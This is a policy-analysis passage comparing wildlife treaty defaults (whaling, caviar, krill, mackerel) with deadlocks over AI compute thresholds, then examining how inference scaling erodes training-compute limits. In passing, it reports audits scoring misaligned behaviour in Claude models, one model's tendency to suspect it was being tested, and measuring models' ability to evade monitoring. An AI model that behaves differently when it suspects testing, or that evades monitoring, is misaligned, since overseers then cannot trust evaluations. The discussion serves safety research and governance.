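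The timing also suggests that strictness alone did not make Japan leave. The ban affected Japan most in the late 1980s, when its Antarctic catch dropped from 1,941 whales in one season to 273 in the next. Japan stayed in the IWC for another three decades, hunting under permits and asking for exceptions. In 1993, for instance, it sought an emergency allocation of minke whales rather than an end to the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Nations Try to Chip Away at International Commission Ban*. In 1994 the IWC accepted a method for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to set a commercial limit, so by 2018 Japan had good reason to think that no evidence about whale numbers would get the ban lifted.

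Iceland's reasons for leaving are less clear. It left only two years after the review deadline, so the burden of the ban and the lack of progress towards lifting it could both explain the departure. The two causes are also connected, because a dispute over purpose matters less to a state that still has a small quota. The permits probably helped keep Japan in the IWC for the same reason.

States may instead have stayed in CITES because they had nothing to gain by leaving, whether or not they thought the rule was legitimate. A state that leaves the IWC is free to hunt whales, but a caviar exporter that left CITES would still find that importers refused its caviar. An AI treaty that denied advanced chips to states outside it would work similarly.

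Much of the protection survived the departures. The IWC still has 88 member governments, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, and Iceland came back. When Japan left, it ended its Antarctic hunt and limited commercial whaling to its own waters. EIA counts more than 44,000 whales killed under the exemptions between 1986 and August 2024, or a little over 1,100 a year. Whalers killed about 2.9 million in the twentieth century, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC member states block plans to restart commercial whaling*, an average of 29,000 a year. Stocks had collapsed long before the ban, so the moratorium can't account for the whole difference. The protection may be weakening, since the EU proposed the 2024 resolution in response to what it called a significant expansion of Japanese commercial whaling.

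Strict defaults do not necessarily destroy a treaty's legitimacy. The whaling default led only two members to leave the IWC, one of them temporarily, and it never bound Norway. But the members who left or objected were mostly those whose conduct it was meant to change, and an AI treaty could lose far more in the same way.

### Krill: one limit lapsed and another held

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which acts by consensus, limits the catch of krill, small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. One of its limits is a cap of 620,000 tonnes a season for the South Atlantic sector, where nearly all krill fishing takes place. The cap is far below the 5.61 million tonnes that CCAMLR allows in principle, and it applies by default until members agree how to divide the larger amount among smaller areas.

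The other limit spread the catch out. From 2009, fleets could take no more than 25% of the cap, or 155,000 tonnes, from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. But this rule had an expiry date, and in 2024 the members failed to agree on extending it for another year. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) shows that the catch around the peninsula rose from 164,641 tonnes in the 2024 season to 359,266 in 2025, 2.3 times the old limit. Around South Georgia, it fell from 156,920 tonnes to 5,022.

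The fleets also reached the overall cap for the first time, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early, with a final catch less than 1% over the cap. They reached it again on 12 August 2026, according to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026). In WeAreAquaculture's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year*, the head of Aker QRILL, a Norwegian krill company, said the closure showed that "the system is working". The Fish Site reports that CCAMLR's own Scientific Committee had called the concentration of fishing "not precautionary". The head of Aker QRILL was judging the overall cap, which did work but gave no protection to animals that feed near the peninsula. Two seasons are too few to show whether those animals have suffered, and the catch is small relative to the whole krill stock, which a survey in 2000 put at 56 million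 tonnes.

The lapse has not produced an agreement. In 2025, members tried and failed to combine higher catch limits with more monitoring and parts of a proposed marine reserve. Heilprin (2026) reports in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* that talks failed again this October. They will continue in 2027, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

Norway and China took 89% of the 2025 catch, and they can now fish near the peninsula without conceding anything. They need other members' consent to exceed 620,000 tonnes, which gives the states that want reserves some bargaining power. The cap has constrained fishing only since 2025, so it is too early to say whether that power will be enough. No member appears to have left over either limit.

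### Mackerel: each state sets its own quota

Mackerel swim through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and into international waters where Russia fishes. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends a total catch every year. The governments have not agreed since 2010 on how to share it, so each one announces its own quota.

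ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) finds that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39% since the deadlock began. From 2000 to 2008, when most of the fishing states still agreed on a total, the catches in ICES's records already averaged about 18% above the advice (or above its upper end, where ICES gave a range). The average excess therefore roughly doubled with the deadlock, though some of the growth came from newcomers as mackerel spread north-west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 in 2011, and the Faroese catch grew almost ninefold in two years, to 122,050 tonnes.

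By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to 2.7 million tonnes, below the 3.1 million that ICES treats as the lower safe limit. ICES cut its recommended catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes. Overfishing contributed, but fewer young fish had also been joining the stock, and ICES had revised its methods.

The states blame one another. The Pelagic Advisory Council, which advises the EU on fisheries, accuses Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands of setting excessive quotas and wants trade measures against them (PelAC (2025)). Whoever is most at fault, the default rewarded delay, because a state with a large catch could cite it as grounds for a large permanent share. States therefore had reason to fish hard during the talks. During a deadlock over a loose compute threshold, governments could similarly build data centres and then insist on a threshold that let them use those centres.

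Some of the states did reach agreement. Norway, the United Kingdom and the Faroe Islands made a deal in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined them in a wider one in December 2025, after the stock had fallen below the safe limit. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 60% below the 2025 catch but 72% above the scientific advice. ICES had estimated that a catch of this size would leave a 57% chance of the stock being below the safe limit in 2027, compared with 50% if the states followed its advice. The four parties also chose a firmer default for themselves, under which their shares continue after 2028 unless they agree on new ones or a party gives a year's notice.

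But the deal leaves out the EU, Greenland and Russia. The four parties took about 79% of the total, and Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or another 22.5%. Those shares add up to more than 100% even without the EU and Greenland. In response, the commission that regulates fishing in the area's international waters capped Russia's catch there at 1,495 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also closed their ports to Russian ships carrying more than the limit, as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports.

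This autumn ICES put the mackerel spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes and doubled its recommended catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The chair of a Scottish industry group said this vindicated the states' decision on the 2026 catch (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). One assessment is weak evidence for that, because stock estimates can rise for reasons other than lighter fishing. The new recommendation is still 11% below the 2026 catch (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch*), which implies a 2026 catch of nearly 400,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had recommended. The states still disagree about their shares (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*).

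### Who loses while the deadlock lasts

Whether a default brought parties back to negotiate depended more on who was losing from it than on whether it was tighter or looser. The zero quota for caviar hurt the same states that had to agree, and they compromised within about a year, while they still had caviar worth selling. The zero limit on whaling hurts a few states and suits most of the others, so the majority has had no reason to compromise in 40 years. In the mackerel fishery, every state was losing slowly, but each could gain in the short run by catching more, and four of them agreed only after the stock collapsed.

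A falling compute threshold could resemble either of the strict cases. If it constrained laboratories in both the United States and China, each government would have a reason to settle, as the Caspian exporters did. If most parties had no large laboratories, they could let the threshold fall without losing anything, and the states that had them would be in Japan's position. The whaling record suggests two precautions against that. The treaty should state its purpose clearly, including whether it aims to stop dangerous training permanently or only until it is safe. It should also specify what evidence would justify raising the threshold, and the parties must then act on that evidence. The IWC promised a review and developed a method for setting safe catches, but it left the decision to a vote that whaling states could not win.

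### What carries over to AI

Four cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Long deadlocks also attract attention, so a case where a strict default led to a quick settlement is less likely to be well known. Every pair of cases also differs in something besides the default, such as the value of the catch, the voting rule or the ease of cheating.

None of the limits kept tightening. The whaling and caviar limits were zero and couldn't fall further, so they are evidence about a strict limit that stays fixed. We can't use them to estimate how much compliance a falling compute threshold would lose with each cut.

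The industries were also small. Commercial whaling mattered to a few coastal regions and to national pride, and wild caviar was a luxury, whereas advanced AI matters to the world's largest companies and to national security. Japan eventually left the IWC over whaling, and a government could leave an AI treaty much sooner if a ban made it lose its leading laboratories. The survival of the IWC and CITES is therefore closer to a best case for strict defaults than to a typical one.

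Partial compliance also achieves more with a whaling ban than with a ban on dangerous AI training. Every whale that Japan stopped killing was a gain, whatever Norway did. If one government objects to a training ban and its laboratories go ahead, the others may lose most of the benefit. A right to object like the IWC's could work for a reporting threshold, because each report is useful by itself, but it would defeat a ban on training.

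A loose default would probably do more harm with AI compute than in the wildlife cases, because the spread of a dangerous model is permanent, whereas mackerel can recover once states fish less and CCAMLR could restore its limit around the Antarctic Peninsula next year.

The krill catch limits are the most useful model for drafting, because the firm overall cap stayed in force when the more detailed rule lapsed. An AI treaty could likewise keep a basic limit in force if its more detailed rules expired. But a frozen limit in FLOP, unlike one in tonnes, would still loosen in effect.

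## Tests of inference compute: whether training thresholds still separate dangerous models

The defaults compared so far all change a limit on training compute. But a model also becomes more capable when its users use more compute on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. If the gain is large enough, a model trained far below the threshold could be as dangerous as one trained above it, whichever way the threshold drifts. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* suggests that the assumptions behind training-compute rules may be breaking down for this reason.

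### How a finished model gets more capable

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying another approach if one fails. Users can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best or most common answer. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) call longer reasoning *sequential* scaling and repeated attempts *parallel* scaling. Their theory reproduces a result often seen in experiments, that accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute grows by a given factor.

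Agent software runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and the results of its earlier actions. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this can turn a modest model into a powerful agent, whose capability lies in the software as much as in the model.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

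1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries and a 99.4% chance in 100. But someone has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. These figures also assume that the model has the same 5% chance on every problem. If it solves half of the problems in a test 10% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 5%, but no number of attempts will take it past 50%.

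Training and inference can partly replace each other, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues illustrate with board games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, while DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go with orders of magnitude fewer, because training had taught it which moves were worth examining.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

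*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two uses of inference that affect a treaty very differently. At deployment, users pay for extra compute every time they run the model, and that compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. During training, a developer runs a model at length to produce good solutions, then trains a model on them. A treaty can count that compute, as the EU does when it includes synthetic data generation in a model's total.

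AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, shows how the second use works. DeepMind had a model play 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. The search made it a much stronger but slower player. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, so the next version played better without searching. It then repeated the cycle. Ord thinks the same method could make the abilities of language models grow explosively, most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that good reasoning examples have become so cheap to produce that the conditions for such a loop now exist, although public data don't show whether anyone is running one.

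The two uses also differ in how quickly a dangerous model could have widespread effects. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a new model has less immediate effect on the world. A thief who steals its weights still has to pay for the inference. A model that has learned from long reasoning during training can be cheap to run, which removes both limits.

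### How much training the extra inference replaces

Ord concludes from earlier research that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. If *T* is a model's training compute, *k* the factor by which its users increase inference, and *x* the exchange rate, the model performs like one trained with

*T* × *k*^*x* FLOP,

where *x* is between 0.5 and 1. Ord uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb.

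| Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training, *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.7 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold | 100-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 630-fold | 10,000-fold |

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that training and inference compute trade off one for one, so doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Under this assumption, extra inference compute has the same diminishing returns as extra training compute.

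Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a model trained to reason at length. On three tests of science and mathematics, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute. This figure includes the benefits of both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

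In *How well does RL scale*, Ord tried to separate the gains from inference and reinforcement learning, using the charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, and he finds a similar climb on many reasoning tests. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the returns to reinforcement learning may be higher than Ord estimates, since his main estimate comes from a single pair of charts.

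If Ord's estimate is about right, a threshold on total training compute limits reinforcement learning only after developers have made the gains that need the least compute. Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the usual share that Heim and Koessler found for fine-tuning. Increasing that hundredfold only about doubles total training compute. Another hundredfold increase takes the total to 101 times the pre-training compute, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss.

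In the newest experiment, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how developers should train a model if they know users will run it many times. They fitted formulas to 106 language models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Every model had the same inference budget, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rule of 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter recommends. When they trained such models, these beat the standard ones, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

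A developer could use this result to get better performance without exceeding a fixed threshold. Under the usual rule, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model with about 290 billion parameters. The same FLOP could train a model a tenth of that size on ten times as much text, and its users could make ten attempts at a problem with the compute the larger model needs for one. But Roberts and colleagues tested only tiny models on eight simple tasks, such as school science questions, recall of facts and short arithmetic problems, and extrapolated from there to 10^25 FLOP. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the result applies only if someone can pick out the right one.

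### Where extra inference stops helping

Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing. Ord doubted that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the normal inference with a model like GPT-4. In *How well does RL scale* he notes that some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80%. Yet on a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI has shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. The models also differ in training, so the results don't give a clean exchange rate between training and inference compute.

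The height of the plateau depends on the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare generating more answers with training on more data. In this model, generating more answers is the better use of compute if a reliable scoring program can choose among them and the task is fairly easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

None of these experiments tested a dangerous task. Some hacking probably resembles the programming tests, because an attacker can try an exploit and immediately see whether it works. An attacker who asked for a biological weapon would need a laboratory to check each design, so a thousand attempts would help much less. The exchange rates from mathematics are therefore a better guide to cyberattacks than to biology.

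### Models with the same loss and different abilities

In December 2026 Anthropic published data showing how far pretraining loss and capability can diverge. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) had proposed limits on pretraining loss, and Kaplan replied by comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures.

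| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Within each company, models with similar loss had different scores. Three Sonnet models with nearly equal loss scored about 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a much lower loss, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher with the same loss as GPT-4o. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

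The gains come from reinforcement learning as well as from inference. Reasoning models usually think for longer during a test, and the index doesn't separate the effect of that from what they learned in training. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones. But reasoning models beat their base models on mathematics and science tests even when users turn off the longer thinking, so at least part of the improvement is in the weights. A threshold can count the compute behind that part only if it covers all training, not just pre-training.

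In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected much less divergence. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training were worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about tenfold. They thought these improvements were unlikely to let models "skip multiple generations" and match models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for early reasoning models is within their range. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 counts against their wider expectation, because a model with weaker pre-training performed better, but it doesn't refute them, since the data don't include how much compute OpenAI used for either model.

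Their advice to count only pre-training has held up less well, because it would leave out the stage that produced the largest gains in the table and give developers a reason to move compute there. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training loss would have the same effect and might make models less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better), while faulty reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

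Pre-training still matters, however. Between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and an unreleased model in November, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. The model with the lowest loss is also the strongest Anthropic uses internally. Heim and Koessler were therefore right that a strong base model remains valuable. But a strong base model no longer requires an enormous training run, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

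### If small models can be dangerous, direction may matter less

Inference could make it irrelevant whether the threshold drifts tighter or looser, if dangerous capability came from models below any threshold that inspectors could enforce. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP once its users multiply inference by 10,000. His own rule of thumb gives an equivalent training compute of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the full range of exchange rates between inference and training compute gives anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. He suggested in 2025 that OpenAI's deep research tool might already be more capable than a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that threshold.

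Suppose a capability becomes dangerous in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and used with ordinary amounts of inference. If users can usefully multiply inference by 100, the threshold has to be about 4 × 10^24 to cover every model that could reach the same capability. If they can multiply it by 10,000, it has to be about 1.6 × 10^23. The earlier calculations assumed that inspectors could reliably find runs down to 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold would still work in the first case but not in the second. Even in the first case, with threefold algorithmic progress a year, a threshold that kept pace would reach the inspectors' limit after 1.3 years, compared with 4.2 years without the extra inference.

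Inference also takes chips. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP under the usual rule has about 91 billion parameters, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much compute would occupy one H100 chip for about 76 minutes, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for training. The 16 chips that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored could do this about 300 times a day, or somewhat less often in practice, because inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training. Doing it a million times a day would take some 53,000 chips, which are much harder to hide.

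The argument that the direction of drift matters less is therefore strongest for harms that need only a few excellent answers, such as designing a weapon. It is much weaker for harms that need many AI workers, such as automated AI research or a mass hacking campaign, because anyone using extra inference to make up for a weak model would need a large data centre. That protection also erodes as inference costs fall. Epoch AI estimates that they fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and at that rate a task that costs 10,000 times too much today would become affordable in four to six years.

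### If inference gains keep growing, direction matters more

Extra inference compute, like better algorithms, can loosen a frozen threshold by making models trained below it more capable. Its effect on the default depends on whether the gain happens once or continues. A single tenfold gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. The parties should account for a one-time gain by setting a lower threshold at the start, without changing the schedule afterwards. They can avoid that correction if they follow Heim and Koessler's advice to judge danger by finished systems, with their reasoning and tools, instead of by base models.

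A continuing gain makes a frozen threshold loosen faster every year. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year and users increase inference on each task by a factor of *s*, the best capability available below the threshold rises as if training compute had grown by

*a* × *s*^*x* each year.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If users put all of the agent growth into longer work on each task, then with *a* = 3 and *x* = 0.7 the threshold loosens by a factor of 8.7 a year instead of 3. After three years of deadlock, it would have loosened by a factor of about 670 instead of 27.

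This is close to an upper limit, because users will spend much of the new capacity on more tasks instead of longer ones, and plateaus limit what longer work can achieve. Some estimates of algorithmic progress already include these gains. The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the scores of reasoning models, and Ho's tenfold estimate includes post-training, so adding an inference factor to either would count the same gains twice.

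Growth in the capability index nearly doubled in 2024, which suggests that at least part of the gain continues. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that progress in the best models sped up when reasoning models appeared and then kept up the new pace. A one-off gain would have produced a jump followed by a return to the old rate. The 2024 speedup came mostly from OpenAI's models, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, while others credit AI agents that help with research.

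The index also reflects bigger training runs and better pre-training, so the doubling doesn't measure the effect of inference alone. It is still evidence against a frozen threshold, and against a schedule based only on pre-training efficiency. If a technical body measured progress every year, as considered earlier for algorithms, it should test models with as much inference as a determined user could afford.

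### If models that reason need their own threshold, direction matters differently

Ord suggests that regulators might keep compute thresholds workable by using two. The rule would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that was trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. He still prefers it to adding deployment compute to the total, because that could make the same model legal for one user and illegal for another, depending on how long each ran it.

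The experiments support a lower threshold for reasoning models but don't settle how much lower it should be. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to match one trained with 10^26, users would have to multiply inference compute by 100 at the most favourable exchange rate between training and inference, by about 720 at Ord's rate, and by 10,000 at the least favourable. The tenfold gain that Epoch AI measured in early reasoning models would justify only a threshold of 10^25 for reasoning models, alongside 10^26 for other models. Lowering it to 10^24 makes sense to allow for better methods, or for a ban where missing a dangerous model would be catastrophic.

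A harder problem is that nearly every leading developer now trains models to reason. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues already listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, among others, in 2025. The exception would apply to most of the models that matter, so Ord's rule would work much like a single threshold of 10^24. A developer could also release the weights of a model not trained to reason and let someone else add the reasoning later. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly closes that gap with a separate limit on post-training.

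If reasoning models have a lower threshold than other models, each threshold needs its own default for a deadlock. If inspectors can't find runs smaller than 10^24 FLOP, the lower threshold would start as low as it can be enforced, and only the upper one could fall. If the upper one fell threefold a year, it would meet the lower one after 4.2 years. The choice between tightening and loosening would then matter mainly for models that don't reason, and the parties' most important decision would be where to set the initial threshold for those that do. They would also have to define a reasoning model before any deadlock, preferably by the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning, since a definition based on behaviour would invite new disputes.

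### What inspectors could watch besides training

Ansari found in a September 2026 survey that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging voluntary code impose no duties on inference at deployment. He also rated twenty ways to govern inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement, on a scale from ideas that no one has built to technology already in commercial use. Fifteen received the top rating.

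That rating means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology, not that it would satisfy an inspector. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings describe large commercial services and apply poorly to models that people run on their own computers. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, though a cloud company's external controls may survive.

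Monitoring inference is also more intrusive than monitoring training. A cloud company has few customers who rent thousands of chips for months, but its AI services receive huge numbers of small requests, often from other programs. Checking those requests means looking at what people ask. Treaty inspectors could avoid most of this intrusion by counting the chips used for inference and ignoring the content. They would then notice a data centre running a million long tasks a day, but not a set of 16 chips running a few hundred.

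Kaplan would have companies track how well finished models can evade monitoring, in addition to the measures McCandlish favours. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could test models before release. A treaty could require the same access, but a government could hide a military model from evaluators. Ansari similarly found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Controls on inference could therefore help enforce a treaty against companies and criminals, but they couldn't replace a training threshold between governments that have stopped cooperating.
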